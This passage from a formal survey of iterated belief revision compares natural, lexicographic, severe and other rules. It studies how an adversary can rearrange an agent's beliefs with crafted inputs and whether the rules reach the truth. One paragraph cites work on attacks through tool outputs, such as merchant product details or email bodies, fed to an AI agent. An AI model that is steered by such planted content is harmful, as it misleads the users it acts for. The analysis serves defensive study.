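Liberatore tests ten rules. Three are natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. The other seven tie worlds together as they revise:

- *Full meet revision* moves the most plausible A-worlds to first place and ties everything else behind them.
- *Very radical revision* keeps the A-worlds in their old order and ties all the ¬A-worlds behind them.
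- *Severe revision* moves the most plausible A-worlds to first place, ties the other worlds that were level with or ahead of them, and leaves the less plausible worlds alone. It has three variants, called moderate, deep and plain.
- *Radical revision* treats the worlds in last place as impossible.

His results, for agents with at least two basic statements, fall into four groups.

| Rules | Learnable | Correcting | Damascan | Equating | Dogmatic | Amnesic | Plastic |
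|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, restrained, lexicographic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full meet, plain severe | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Radical | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision give very different weight to the latest input. They are in the same row of the table because an adversary can reverse the whole ordering under any of them, given enough inputs.

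### Building an ordering from the back

The proof for natural revision shows how the adversary can produce a target ordering. The only condition is that worlds tied in the target must already be tied in the agent's present ordering. The adversary divides the target into groups of tied worlds, from G₁, the most plausible, to Gₖ, the least. It then sends one input for each group, starting with Gₖ and ending with G₁. Each input states that the actual world is in that group.

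1. The adversary sends Gₖ. All its worlds are tied, so they are all equally the most plausible worlds satisfying the input. Natural revision moves the whole group to the front and leaves the other worlds in their old order.
2. The adversary sends Gₖ₋₁. No world belongs to two groups, so these worlds have not moved, and they are still tied with one another. They go to the front, ahead of Gₖ.
3. The same thing happens with each further group. After every input, the groups sent so far stand at the front in their target order, with the leftover worlds behind them.
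4. After G₁ there are no leftover worlds, and the agent has the target ordering.

All worlds are tied in the flat ordering, so the condition holds for every target and natural revision is learnable. Reversing an ordering keeps its groups and changes only their sequence, so the condition also holds for reversals and natural revision is damascan.

On these inputs, lexicographic and restrained revision give the same result as natural revision. All the A-worlds are tied, so natural revision moves all of them, as lexicographic revision does. Restrained revision also moves them all, and the input cannot break ties among the remaining worlds because none of them satisfies it.

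The same reasoning applies beyond these three rules, to any rule that satisfies the AGM postulates and C2. Suppose such a rule receives an input whose worlds are all tied. AGM puts those worlds first, with all others behind them, and C2 keeps the others in their old order. This fixes the entire new ordering, so the rule follows the recipe exactly, whatever else its designer has built into it. C2 lets an agent recover from a corrected lie, but it also guarantees that the adversary's inputs have their intended effect.

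For example, if the purchasing agent uses restrained revision and has just heard that the registry is inaccurate, its ordering is p¬q, pq, ¬p¬q, ¬pq. Three inputs, each a complete description of one world, reverse this ordering.

| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | p¬q | pq | ¬p¬q | ¬pq |
| pq | pq | p¬q | ¬p¬q | ¬pq |
| ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q | pq | p¬q | ¬pq |
| ¬pq | ¬pq | ¬p¬q | pq | p¬q |

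The full recipe would begin with p¬q, which comes last in the target order, but the adversary can skip that input because the other three worlds will all move ahead of p¬q anyway. In general, an adversary needs at most n − 1 inputs to put n worlds into any strict order. It does not need to know the agent's starting order, because each input moves a single world to the front regardless of where that world was before.

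In the worst case, natural revision needs at least n − 1 inputs to turn one ordering of n worlds into another. Suppose the ordering has no ties and the target is its reverse. Each input moves at most one world to the front, and worlds that have not moved keep their order relative to each other. Reversal changes the order of every pair, so at most one world can stay unmoved. The bound is also exact for an agent that starts with no opinions. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) shows that m natural revisions of the flat ordering produce at most m + 1 levels of plausibility, so producing n levels takes at least n − 1 revisions.

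### How lexicographic revision shortens the attack

Under lexicographic revision, the adversary can reverse the same ordering with only two inputs, both ordinary claims that do not completely describe any world. It first sends q, "the registry is accurate", which moves the two q-worlds ahead of the others and gives pq, ¬pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q. It then sends ¬p, "the supplier is not genuine", and the order becomes ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q, which is the required reversal.

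Under lexicographic revision, an adversary can put 2ᵐ worlds into a chosen strict order with m inputs, where m is the number of basic statements, whatever ordering the agent started with. The latest input makes the main division between worlds, the one before it divides each half, and so on. The old ordering matters only for worlds that no input has separated. To produce the chosen order, the adversary numbers its places in binary and sends one input for each binary digit, beginning with the last digit.

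Ten basic statements give 1,024 possible worlds, and under lexicographic revision ten inputs can put them into any strict order. Natural revision may need 1,023 inputs, and so may restrained revision, which works the same way once there are no ties to break. An agent's ordering is therefore by far the easiest to rearrange completely if the agent gives the latest input the most weight, as lexicographic revision does.

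However, the inputs may have to be very long. There are 1,024! strict orderings of 1,024 worlds, a number with 2,640 digits, so specifying one takes about 8,800 bits. For most targets, the ten inputs together must contain roughly that much information, however the adversary words them. Some orderings need much shorter inputs. If the agent begins with no opinions, ten inputs that each assert one basic statement are enough to rank all 1,024 worlds. *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) also notes that short histories of lexicographic revision produce some orderings and very long ones produce others.

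### Two limits on the adversary

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision never restore a tie between worlds. With each input, natural revision may split one group of tied worlds and the other two rules may split several, but none of the three joins worlds from different groups. If two worlds are tied after a stream of inputs of any length, they were therefore tied before it.

For the purchasing agent in its original state, with pq first, p¬q second, and ¬pq and ¬p¬q tied for last, this leaves 30 of the 75 possible orderings reachable. Six of them keep the two ¬p-worlds tied, and the other 24 have no ties. Once an input separates the ¬p-worlds, only those 24 remain reachable.

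This is only partly beneficial. The agent originally had no opinion about the registry if the supplier turned out to be a fraud, which was reasonable because it knew nothing relevant. Once it has formed an opinion, no later input, honest or otherwise, can restore the suspended judgement. With no ties left, only one world is ever ranked first, so the agent always has a definite view about every basic statement. An adversary can therefore only replace one complete set of opinions with another, and cannot make the agent doubtful.

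The other limit is that a rule can never return an agent to total ignorance if it satisfies the success postulate and ignores tautologies, statements true in every world. Liberatore proves this by supposing that some input A has made the ordering flat, with all worlds in first place. By success, A is true in all of them, so A is a tautology. But the rule ignores tautologies, so the ordering was already flat before A arrived.

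Liberatore points out that we could avoid this result by stipulating, for instance, that natural revision flattens the ordering whenever it receives a tautology. The altered rule can reach every ordering from every other, though he doubts there is a good reason for the exception. Agent designers would have a further reason to avoid the exception, since a tautology such as "the supplier is genuine or it isn't" would then erase everything the agent believed.

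The guarantee against total ignorance offers little protection under some revision rules, because an adversary can still bring the agent very close to that state. Under very radical revision, the adversary can describe one world in full and then deny that description. The agent then ranks all the other worlds equally, in first place. With ten basic statements, there are 1,024 possible worlds, and the agent has ruled out only one.

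### Rules that merge worlds

Severe revision lets an agent restore ties, but the agent can lose beliefs about matters the evidence didn't mention. Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues, in *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*, describe this rule as Daniel Lehmann's ranked revision and note that it violates C2. Suppose the purchasing agent, in its original state, hears the lie ¬p. Severe revision puts the two ¬p-worlds in first place and ties pq and p¬q behind them. If the agent then hears the correction p, pq and p¬q tie for first place. The agent trusts the supplier again, but it no longer has an opinion about the registry, which neither message mentioned.

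For severe revision, Liberatore's method of reaching an arbitrary target ordering starts by destroying the old one. The adversary sends a world from last place, which leaves all the other worlds tied, and then builds the target. To do this, it must know which world to send. Under very radical revision, it can use a fixed sequence that works from any starting ordering. Liberatore wonders whether destroying the old ordering first is only a mathematical trick, or whether wiping out old beliefs may really be easier than changing them one at a time.

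Radical revision treats worlds in last place as impossible. When an input A arrives, the rule keeps the A-worlds that are not already in last place in their old order and ties all other worlds in last place. A world that reaches last place is meant to stay there, whatever the agent hears later.

In the purchasing agent's original state, the ¬p-worlds are in last place, so it regards a fraudulent supplier as impossible. If it hears the lie ¬q, it puts p¬q in first place and ties the other three worlds behind it. This makes pq, the world it previously believed in, impossible as well. If the correction q then arrives, only impossible worlds satisfy it, so the rule puts no world in first place and all four end up tied. The agent is left with no beliefs, not even the correction. If it hears q again, it accepts q but still has no opinion about the supplier.

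The supposedly permanent impossibility therefore lasts only while each input is consistent with at least one possible world. An input that contradicts every possible world flattens the ordering, so radical revision is amnesic despite the theorem about total ignorance. Radical revision violates the success postulate on exactly those inputs. Once the ordering is flat, a single further input can give the agent any two-level ordering the adversary wants. The ordering can never gain a third level, though, so the agent will not recover the one it started with.

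An agent that stores ranks can restore ties without violating C2, but only because each input also carries a number. Suppose the adversary can set this number, which is the firmness in Spohn's rule. It first sends the world it wants at rank 0, with firmness 1. Then, for every other world w, it sends "the actual world is not w", with a firmness equal to the rank it wants w to have. The chosen world stays at rank 0, so each later input changes only the rank of w. After n inputs, the agent has exactly the ranks the adversary wanted, whatever ranks it started with. If the adversary may use firmness 0, it can also produce total ignorance.

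### Predicting the long run

A theorem in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (Sauerwald and Beierle, 2022) implies that a designer cannot always find out whether an agent will ever adopt some dangerous belief, even if the designer knows the agent's revision rule, its starting state and the stream it will receive. For every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the paper constructs a revision rule that can carry out the machine's computation and still satisfies the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

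The construction needs only two basic statements, the same number the purchasing agent has. The agent's ranks serve as its memory. One world's rank records the machine's internal state, and another's encodes the contents of the tape as a single number, since ranks can be arbitrarily large. The agent receives the same five inputs repeatedly, and each round carries out one step of the computation. When the machine stops, the last input in the round moves a third world into first place as a signal.

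Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever stop. Therefore, for a rule built for a machine that can run any program, no procedure can determine, for every set of starting ranks, whether repeating those five inputs endlessly will ever bring the signal world into first place. Even if we have confirmed that a rule satisfies all the postulates, we generally know very little about what it will do over a long stream.

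This does not make actual revision rules unpredictable. Sauerwald and Beierle build a special rule for each machine, one that nobody would choose for other reasons. The construction also needs infinitely many states. An agent that stores only an ordering of four worlds has 75 possible states, so if it uses natural, restrained or lexicographic revision and receives a repeating stream, it must eventually cycle. Under lexicographic revision, repeating a stream in full leaves the agent with the same ordering as hearing it once, because the old ordering only decides between worlds that the inputs don't separate, and the first round left those worlds in their original order.

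Predicting a single revision is manageable even when there are many worlds. Schwind and colleagues represent an ordering as a list of formulas, one for each level of plausibility. They prove that for every rule satisfying the AGM postulates, a computer can check whether the agent will believe a given statement after one revision by calling a solver for NP problems, a class that includes many common search puzzles. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In their experiments, programs built on such solvers computed whole revised orderings for large examples in reasonable time.

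Adversaries can use the same methods. In *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements* (2017), Hunter, Schwarzentruber and Tsang study how to find an announcement that will produce the desired beliefs. They prove that the problem is decidable under AGM revision and built a tool, AnnB, that controls robots by manipulating the robots' beliefs.

### What the adversary needs

Each basic statement doubles the number of worlds, so with twenty of them the recipe for an arbitrary ordering may require over a million inputs under natural revision. An agent is also unlikely to store such an ordering world by world because, as Liberatore remarks, no actual agent holds an exponential amount of information. It might instead keep the history of its inputs and work out the ordering when it needs to.

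An adversary usually wants the agent to respond in a certain way to one future event, rather than to control the whole ordering. Two inputs are enough for that, however many worlds there are. Suppose A contradicts the agent's present beliefs, and the adversary wants the agent to conclude B if it ever learns A. The adversary first sends "A and B", which moves some worlds where both are true to the front. It then sends everything the agent believed beforehand, as a single input. Under any rule that satisfies AGM and C2, the worlds that fit the old beliefs return to the front, and those where A and B are both true come directly behind them.

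The purchasing agent would originally have kept trusting the supplier if it had learned that the registry was inaccurate. A competitor can reverse this by sending ¬p¬q and then pq. The agent again believes p and q, but its ordering is now pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q, ¬pq. If it later learns ¬q, it will conclude that the supplier is a fraud. Having more worlds protects the ordering as a whole but not any particular conditional belief.

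To carry out this attack, the adversary must know what the agent currently believes so that it can restore those beliefs. To create an ordering with ties, it must also know which ties already exist, because it can only use those. For a strict target, which has no ties, it needs no such knowledge as long as it knows which basic statements the agent uses.

The agent must also believe the adversary every time, which seems to me the weakest point of the scheme. The method for producing a strict order requires the agent to accept one complete description of the world after another, each incompatible with all the others. A truthful adversary could send at most one of them. An agent that does not satisfy the success postulate might well refuse the rest.

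Anyone with a copy of a strict ordering can in principle restore it after an attack by using the adversary's recipe. An informant who tells only the truth cannot do this, because almost all the inputs in the recipe are false. Restoring the ordering this way doesn't contradict Hunter's 1991 theorem about reversibility, which concerns undoing an input about A with further inputs about A alone.

Finally, the adversary must be free to choose the content of its inputs. It has much less freedom in the attacks that *PIPES* (2026) considers, where it controls only one component of what a tool returns to an AI agent, such as the product details a merchant supplies or the body of an email. It cannot alter the user's request, the agent's instructions or the tools. It can try repeatedly and learn from the results, but it can change only that component each time.

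If the agent could make sure that such a component was used only for claims about certain basic statements, C1 and C2 would guarantee that any two worlds that agree on all those statements keep their relative order, because each input is true in both or false in both. Suppose the adversary can only tell the purchasing agent p or ¬p. It can then produce only three orderings under natural or restrained revision, including the original one, and only two under lexicographic revision. In all of them pq stays ahead of p¬q. But free text can make claims about anything, and the attacks in *PIPES* work by making a component convey information outside its intended role.

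An adversary that can send only p and ¬p can still do lasting harm. Suppose the actual world is pq and the purchasing agent, in its original state, hears the lie ¬p and then the correction p. A lexicographic agent returns to its original ordering. A natural or restrained agent recovers its original beliefs but now ranks p¬q last, behind both ¬p-worlds, so if it ever hears that the registry is inaccurate, it will decide that the supplier is a fraud. No true statement can repair this under either rule, because every true statement holds in pq, which is already ranked first. Natural revision therefore changes nothing, and restrained revision can only break ties.

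## Whether revision reaches the truth when inputs are true, selective or wrong

A revision rule that lets a liar manipulate an agent's beliefs may still work well when the agent's informants are honest. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, who began studying belief revision in the 1990s, was astounded that nobody had asked whether the rules proposed for rational revision were good at finding true beliefs. Formal learning theory provides the tools to answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes the field as dealing with how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions.

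### A true input that misleads

Suppose the supplier is a fraud and the registry is inaccurate, so the actual world is ¬p¬q. The purchasing agent orders the worlds from most to least plausible as ¬pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q, pq. It therefore believes, correctly, that the supplier is a fraud and, wrongly, that the registry is accurate. An informant then truthfully reports ¬q. The most plausible world where ¬q holds is p¬q, so the agent corrects its belief about the registry but now wrongly believes that the supplier is not a fraud. Every AGM rule gives this result for an agent with this order.

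Some beliefs can't be lost this way. Logicians call a belief *safe* if the agent would keep it after any true input. A belief B is safe exactly when it is true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. A true input never rules out the actual world, so the most plausible worlds satisfying it are at least as plausible as the actual world, and B is true in all of them. Conversely, if B is false in some world v at least as plausible as the actual world a, the true input "the actual world is v or a" leaves v among the most plausible remaining worlds, and the agent stops believing B. In the example, the agent's true belief that the supplier is a fraud is not safe, because p¬q is more plausible than the actual world. Its belief that p and q are not both true is safe.

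A safe belief also stays safe as true inputs arrive. Suppose a world w is less plausible than the actual world. If w satisfies a true input, C1 preserves the order of the two worlds, and if it doesn't, C3 does. So no sequence of true inputs can make w as plausible as the actual world. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all satisfy C1 and C3, so under any of them the beliefs that are stable against the truthful adversary are exactly the safe ones. If the actual world is the single most plausible world, all the agent's beliefs are safe, and true inputs can no longer mislead it. The agent can't check whether this condition holds, because it would have to know which world is actual.

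### What it means to find the truth in the end

The misled agent may recover if it keeps listening. Suppose the informant's next true statement is ¬p. The lexicographic agent moved ¬p¬q up to second place when it heard ¬q, so it now puts that world first and is right about everything. The natural agent left ¬pq in second place, so it now moves that world back to first, which restores its original order. If the informant keeps alternating ¬q and ¬p, the natural agent will switch between two wrong views forever. Restrained revision does the same here, because the order has no ties for it to break.

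Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, supply a standard for comparing rules in such cases. They begin with a set of worlds and a set of *observables*, the statements that the agent may receive as inputs. Both sets are countable but may be infinite, and no two worlds make exactly the same observables true. The agent receives an endless stream of observables, which may have the following properties:

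- A *sound* stream contains only inputs that are true in the actual world.
- A *complete* stream contains, at some point, every observable that is true in the actual world.
- A *fair* stream is a complete stream that the corrected adversary could send, with finitely many lies and a later denial of each.

A rule *identifies a world in the limit* if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, the agent eventually ranks that world alone in first place and keeps it there. The agent need not know when this has happened, and it may take arbitrarily long. A rule identifies a set of worlds if it identifies each world in the set. A set of worlds with its observables is *learnable* if some method can identify it. A revision rule is *universal* if, for every learnable set, there is some starting order from which the rule identifies it.

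### Which rules can learn whatever is learnable

Baltag and colleagues compare natural and lexicographic revision with *conditioning*, which deletes every world where the input is false. Conditioning corresponds to accepting each input with firmness ∞ in Spohn's system. They prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal but natural revision is not.

Natural revision can fail to reach the truth even with only three possible worlds. In one example, a machine's sensors can report a leak or a short circuit but can never report that either is absent. At least one fault is present, so the possible worlds are "leak only", "short circuit only" and "both". If the actual world is "leak only", the agent will only ever receive reports of a leak. To settle on the right answer, it must start by ranking "leak only" strictly above "both". By the same argument, it must also start by ranking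 "short circuit only" strictly above "both".

Now suppose both faults are present. A report of the leak brings "leak only" to the front, and a report of the short circuit brings "short circuit only" to the front. "Both" never gets there, because a single fault is a more plausible explanation of each report. No other starting order helps, since it would fail in one of the other two worlds. Under lexicographic revision, however, the leak report moves "leak only" and "both" ahead of "short circuit only", and the short circuit report then puts "both" first, where it stays.

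Baltag and colleagues build the starting order for their universality theorem out of *tell-tales*, a notion from the computer scientist Dana Angluin's work on learning languages. A tell-tale for a world s is a finite set of observables true in s, such that any other world satisfying all of them also satisfies some observable that is false in s. A set of worlds is learnable exactly when every world in it has a tell-tale. The starting order puts each world ahead of all others that satisfy its tell-tale, after some adjustments that prevent circles. Once the agent has heard the actual world's tell-tale, every other world it has not yet ruled out ranks behind the actual one. For the faulty machine, the report of a leak is a tell-tale for "leak only", and "both" also satisfies it, so "leak only" has to rank ahead of "both".

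When there are infinitely many worlds, the theorem can require an odd starting ranking in which no world comes first. Suppose an agent wants to know how many of a firm's invoices are forged, the number has no upper limit, and every input has the form "at most k are forged". A complete stream eventually includes the exact number as a bound, so an agent can find it by always believing the lowest bound it has received. To do this by revision, the agent must start by ranking every number as less plausible than the next larger one, so no number is ranked first. If some number k were ranked first and the real number were larger, every true input would also be true of k, and the agent would never give k up.

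Baltag and colleagues prove that no rule is universal if the starting order must have a most plausible world and the agent must keep its beliefs whenever an input is something it already believes. For orders with no most plausible world, they redefine belief so that the agent believes a statement if it is true in some world and in every world at least as plausible as that one.

If there are finitely many worlds and the agent can also observe the negation of every proposition it can observe, any starting order works under conditioning or lexicographic revision. This is because the true observables together rule out every world but the actual one. The result applies to the purchasing agent if it can receive p, ¬p, q and ¬q.

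### Forgetting the past in order to predict the future

Kelly had already studied natural revision and similar rules in agents that observe a series of outcomes. He found that under some rules built on a strict idea of minimal change, an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past. He called this defect *inductive amnesia* and proposed that avoiding it should be a separate requirement for revision rules.

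The two abilities conflict in a small example with natural revision. An agent expects every delivery from a supplier to arrive on time. The first is late, and the agent concludes that the supplier has become unreliable and that every delivery will be late. The second arrives on time. Natural revision had moved only the "always late" world to the front, so the most plausible world with an on-time second delivery is the agent's original one, in which every delivery is on time. The agent returns to that world and now believes that the first delivery was on time too.

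The agent would have kept the memory if, after the first delivery, it had still thought a punctual second one possible. If an agent of this kind begins by expecting punctuality and then predicts a second late delivery, no ordering of its other fallback worlds can preserve the memory. A lexicographic agent makes the same prediction but keeps the memory, because it has ranked every world with a late first delivery ahead of every world without one.

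### Where natural revision succeeds

In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) accept that natural revision fails at even the simplest problems in Kelly's framework, but prove that it works whenever each world has a finite set of observables that are all true there and not all true in any other world. In that case, an agent that has heard enough can be certain of the answer rather than only converging on it.

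In the proof, the agent starts with all worlds equally plausible. The actual world satisfies every true input, so it always remains among the most plausible. Any other world that fails an input becomes less plausible than the actual world and, as with safe beliefs, cannot regain its position. Eventually the inputs rule out every world but the actual one. An agent that starts this way and uses natural revision forgets nothing when all its inputs are true, but it also predicts nothing, because it has no opinion about any delivery until it hears about it, so Kelly's conflict still holds.

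It follows that natural revision can learn every finite problem in which the agent can observe denials. Earlier work had found it wanting on problems with denials in general, and Baccini and colleagues confirm that it does fail on some infinite ones. (The four-world example that Baltag and colleagues print for this point contains no denials of two of its observables, so it doesn't conflict with the finite result.)

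The starting order matters a great deal, however. Baccini and colleagues characterise the orders that work for finite problems. Each world w must be among the most plausible worlds where some observable is true. If another world ties with w there, w must also be among the most plausible worlds for some observable that is false in the other world. For the purchasing agent, with inputs p, ¬p, q and ¬q, only one of the 75 possible orders works, the one that ties all four worlds. All 75 work under lexicographic revision.

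The agent's original order, with pq first, p¬q second and the two ¬p-worlds tied for last, is among the 74 that fail. If the actual world is ¬p¬q and the agent hears ¬q once and then ¬p forever, it never regains the belief that the registry is inaccurate. Hearing ¬q again would fix this, but repetition does not always work. The agent in the opening example heard both truths infinitely often and still never identified the actual world.

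### Errors that somebody corrects

The three rules that Baltag and colleagues study all perform differently on a fair stream. Conditioning fails at the first false input because it deletes the actual world and cannot restore it. Lexicographic revision still learns every learnable problem in which the agent can observe denials.

The proof uses a property of lexicographic revision. If the agent hears p, then any sequence of other inputs, then ¬p, it ends with the same ordering as if it had never heard the first p. The last input ranks all the ¬p-worlds above all the p-worlds. The earlier p could not have changed the order within either group, since it was true in every world of the group or in none. A corrected lie therefore has no effect on the final ordering, including the conditional beliefs, however much the agent heard in between. After the last correction, the agent is in the same position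 as one that has heard only true inputs.

Baccini and colleagues show that natural revision lacks this protection even with four worlds. Suppose the supplier is genuine and the registry is inaccurate, so the actual world is p¬q, and the agent starts with no opinions. It receives two lies, q and ¬p, then the correction p, and then the correction ¬q repeated forever. The table shows the orderings for their stream, with restrained and lexicographic revision added for comparison. Braces mark ties.

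| Input | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (false) | {pq, ¬pq}, {p¬q, ¬p¬q} | {pq, ¬pq}, {p¬q, ¬p¬q} | {pq, ¬pq}, {p¬q, ¬p¬q} |
| ¬p (false) | ¬pq, pq, {p¬q, ¬p¬q} | ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q |
| p (true) | pq, ¬pq, {p¬q, ¬p¬q} | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q | pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q |
| ¬q (true), then repeated | {p¬q, ¬p¬q}, pq, ¬pq | ¬p¬q, pq, ¬pq, p¬q | p¬q, ¬p¬q, pq, ¬pq |

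The lexicographic agent finds the truth. The natural agent never regains an opinion about the supplier, even though both lies are corrected. The restrained agent does worst, because it ends up convinced that an honest supplier is a fraud. The lie ¬p broke a tie between two of its fallback worlds, and the correction p did not undo this because it moved only pq. If p and ¬q alternated from then on, the natural agent would recover at the next p, but the restrained agent would swing between pq and ¬p¬q and never reach p¬q.

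Even without errors, natural revision works on this problem only if it starts from complete ignorance, so choosing a different starting order would not help. Baccini and colleagues conclude that natural revision is not universal on fair streams, even for finite problems with denials.

A lexicographic agent gives the latest input the most weight, so its ordering is easy to rearrange, but one honest correction can also erase a lie completely. Which effect matters more depends on whether the last input comes from an honest source or an adversary.

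### True inputs about the agent's own beliefs

An informant can also make true statements about what the agent believes. Baltag and Smets showed in 2011 that such inputs can prevent some revision processes from ever settling, even though each input is true when the agent receives it. Baccini and colleagues list this as a known shortcoming of natural revision.

Suppose the purchasing agent is in its original state and the supplier is a fraud. An informant says, "At least one of your present beliefs is false." This rules out pq, the only world in which all the agent's present beliefs are true, so the natural agent moves p¬q to the front. It still trusts the supplier but now distrusts the registry. The informant repeats the sentence, which is still true. Because the agent's beliefs have changed, the sentence now rules out p¬q, and the agent returns to pq. If the informant repeats the sentence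 forever, the agent keeps alternating between two wrong views. A restrained agent does the same.

Two messages are enough to correct a lexicographic agent. The first ranks pq last and the second ranks p¬q last, which leaves the two ¬p-worlds in front. The agent then believes that the supplier is a fraud and has no opinion about the registry. It no longer has any false beliefs, so a truthful informant has to stop.

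The agent's conditional beliefs may keep changing, though. Let p mean that the supplier is genuine, and let q be a claim about the registry. Suppose both are true, and the agent ranks the possible worlds pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q, from most to least plausible. An informant keeps saying, "Either the supplier is genuine, or he is a fraud and, if you learned that, you would draw the wrong conclusion about the registry." This is true every time because the supplier is genuine. But each repetition swaps the last two worlds in the ranking, so the agent never settles what it would believe about the registry if the supplier proved to be a fraud.

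With finitely many worlds and only true inputs, conditioning always settles, because each input either deletes some worlds or changes nothing. Under lexicographic revision, the agent's beliefs about the supplier and the registry also always settle, even if its conditional beliefs do not. The number of worlds level with or ahead of the actual world can only fall, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, all of these worlds satisfy every input, since any that failed one would drop behind the actual world. Their order therefore stays fixed. The first-place worlds are among them and determine the agent's beliefs, so those beliefs stay fixed too.

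The settled beliefs may still be false. No input contradicts them once they settle, so they are guaranteed to be true only if the informant eventually contradicts every false belief the agent keeps. An informant who says only true things but never contradicts one of the agent's false beliefs can leave the agent holding it forever.

### How often the rules succeed on random problems

In theorems about the limit, a rule fails if a single stream defeats it, however rare that stream is. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, measured how often rules fail on random problems. They ran several series of 200 tests. Each test had about five worlds, about 12 observables, a random starting order and a randomly chosen actual world. The agent received a sound and complete sequence with two to four more inputs than there were observables.

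| Rule | Tests in which the agent found the actual world |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 94–98% |
| Lexicographic revision | 97–99% |
| Natural revision | 77–82% |

Even the universal rules sometimes failed because some of the random problems were not learnable. Conditioning and lexicographic revision always produce the same beliefs when all inputs are true, so the small gap between them probably comes from how the program ran, not from a difference in learning power. The larger gap for natural revision is consistent with the theory. The experiment did not select streams to cause trouble, as an adversary would, so a success rate near 80% may not carry over to adversarial evidence.

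The same study tested agents with biases. A *stubborn* agent ignores an input that contradicts certain statements until it has received that input a set number of times. If the number is two for every statement, a complete and truthful stream that mentions each fact exactly once never changes the agent's ordering. A stream in which every true observable recurs forever avoids this problem. A *framing* bias makes the agent interpret an input as more specific than what the informant said, and the narrower claim may be false even when the original is true. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk found that biased agents generally did worse than unbiased ones.

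The exception was an *anchored* agent, which picks one world at random whenever several tie for first place. If two worlds tie and one is actual, an anchored agent that uses conditioning keeps one and discards the other, so it is equally likely to find the truth at once or lose it for good. Anchored natural revision doesn't discard worlds, and it did better than natural revision without anchoring. The advantage was larger when the agent had a limited budget. The budget started at a number up to 100 and halved with each revision, and the agent stopped when the budget fell below one. That allows at most seven revisions, too few for an unanchored agent to eliminate every tie.

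### Errors that never stop

Fair streams eventually become free of errors, but real sources seldom do. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, a 2026 conference paper, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny let the errors continue forever. No rule that satisfies the success postulate can then settle on the truth, because a single false input makes the agent's beliefs false even after hundreds of correct ones.

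They therefore use *improvement*, which makes an input more plausible without requiring the agent to believe it at once. When an input arrives, the agent adds a fixed number x to the rank of every world where the input is false. It then subtracts the lowest rank from all ranks, so that the most plausible worlds return to zero. An agent that receives the same input often enough will come to believe it.

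Unlike Spohn's conditionalisation, this rule makes every repetition count. Apart from the starting ranks, the agent in effect counts how many inputs each world contradicts and believes in the worlds with the lowest count. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the final ranks, so an adversary gains nothing by speaking last.

Schwind and colleagues model each input as a random set of worlds, those where it is true. They make two assumptions:

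- *Reliability:* at every step, the probability that the input is true in the actual world exceeds the probability that it is true in any other given world by at least some fixed margin ε.
- *Independence:* whether one input is true in one world has no influence on whether it is true in another world, or on any other input.

Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent ranks the actual world alone in first place approaches 1, whatever ranks it started with. Each input changes the gap between the actual world and a given rival by x, by −x or not at all, and on average widens it by at least xε. The expected gap after n inputs is therefore at least the initial gap plus nxε. Random variation grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so the average widening eventually outweighs it.

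The theorem can hold even when most inputs are false. If each input has a 30% chance of being true in the actual world and a 10% chance of being true in any other given world, about 70% of the inputs are false, and the agent still converges. The false inputs are true in different worlds, so no other single world fits as many inputs as the actual one.

Schwind and colleagues also calculate how quickly the gap between the truth and a given rival grows. With x = 1, a margin of 0.2 and equal starting ranks, the probability that the rival is still no more than ten ranks behind the truth is at most 61% after 100 inputs, 11% after 200 and 0.03% after 500.

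Their simulations suggest that convergence is usually faster than these bounds imply. They used six basic statements, which give 64 worlds, set x to 1 and started every world at rank zero. Each input included the actual world with probability p and each other world with a lower probability q. If an input contained no worlds, they drew another. They counted an agent as having converged once it had the actual world alone in first place for 50 steps in a row, and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences. The mean time before such a run began was under 50 steps with a margin p − q of 0.2. It never exceeded 200 steps with a margin of 0.1 or more, but did with a margin of 0.05. Convergence was slowest when p was near one half. It was faster than one might expect when p was low, and the researchers suggest this is partly because redrawing empty inputs may favour the actual world.

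### What an unrestricted adversary need not supply

The results for sound streams depend on completeness, and an adversary can make a stream incomplete without lying. In the opening example, if an informant repeats ¬q forever and never mentions ¬p, the agent keeps trusting a fraudulent supplier under every AGM rule. Even conditioning and lexicographic revision fail, because nothing the agent hears distinguishes p¬q from ¬p¬q. A dishonest supplier would naturally disclose the state of the registry and say nothing about itself.

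An adversary that must eventually tell the whole truth can still choose when to tell each part of it. It can send ¬q a million times before it sends ¬p, and the stream still counts as complete. A guarantee that the agent will reach the truth in the limit is therefore of little use if the agent acts before then, for example by paying an invoice.

Fair streams also require that the errors eventually stop and that someone corrects them. If an adversary sends a false q after the last honest report of ¬q, the lexicographic agent will believe q permanently, because no later input moves the true world back ahead of the q-worlds. If the adversary can keep lying, the agent's beliefs never settle on the truth even when an honest informant corrects every lie, because the agent believes each lie until the correction arrives and then believes the next one.

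Improvement can tolerate endless errors only if they are scattered. Suppose an adversary controls a share f of the inputs and always sends a complete description of the same false world. With x = 1, each of its inputs narrows the gap between the truth and that world by one rank, while honest inputs with margin m widen it by m on average. If f is greater than m/(1 + m), the agent eventually ranks the false world as more plausible than the truth. With a margin of 0.2, the adversary needs slightly more than one input in six, and each further input then strengthens the agent's false belief on average.

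## Rules that refuse or discount inputs

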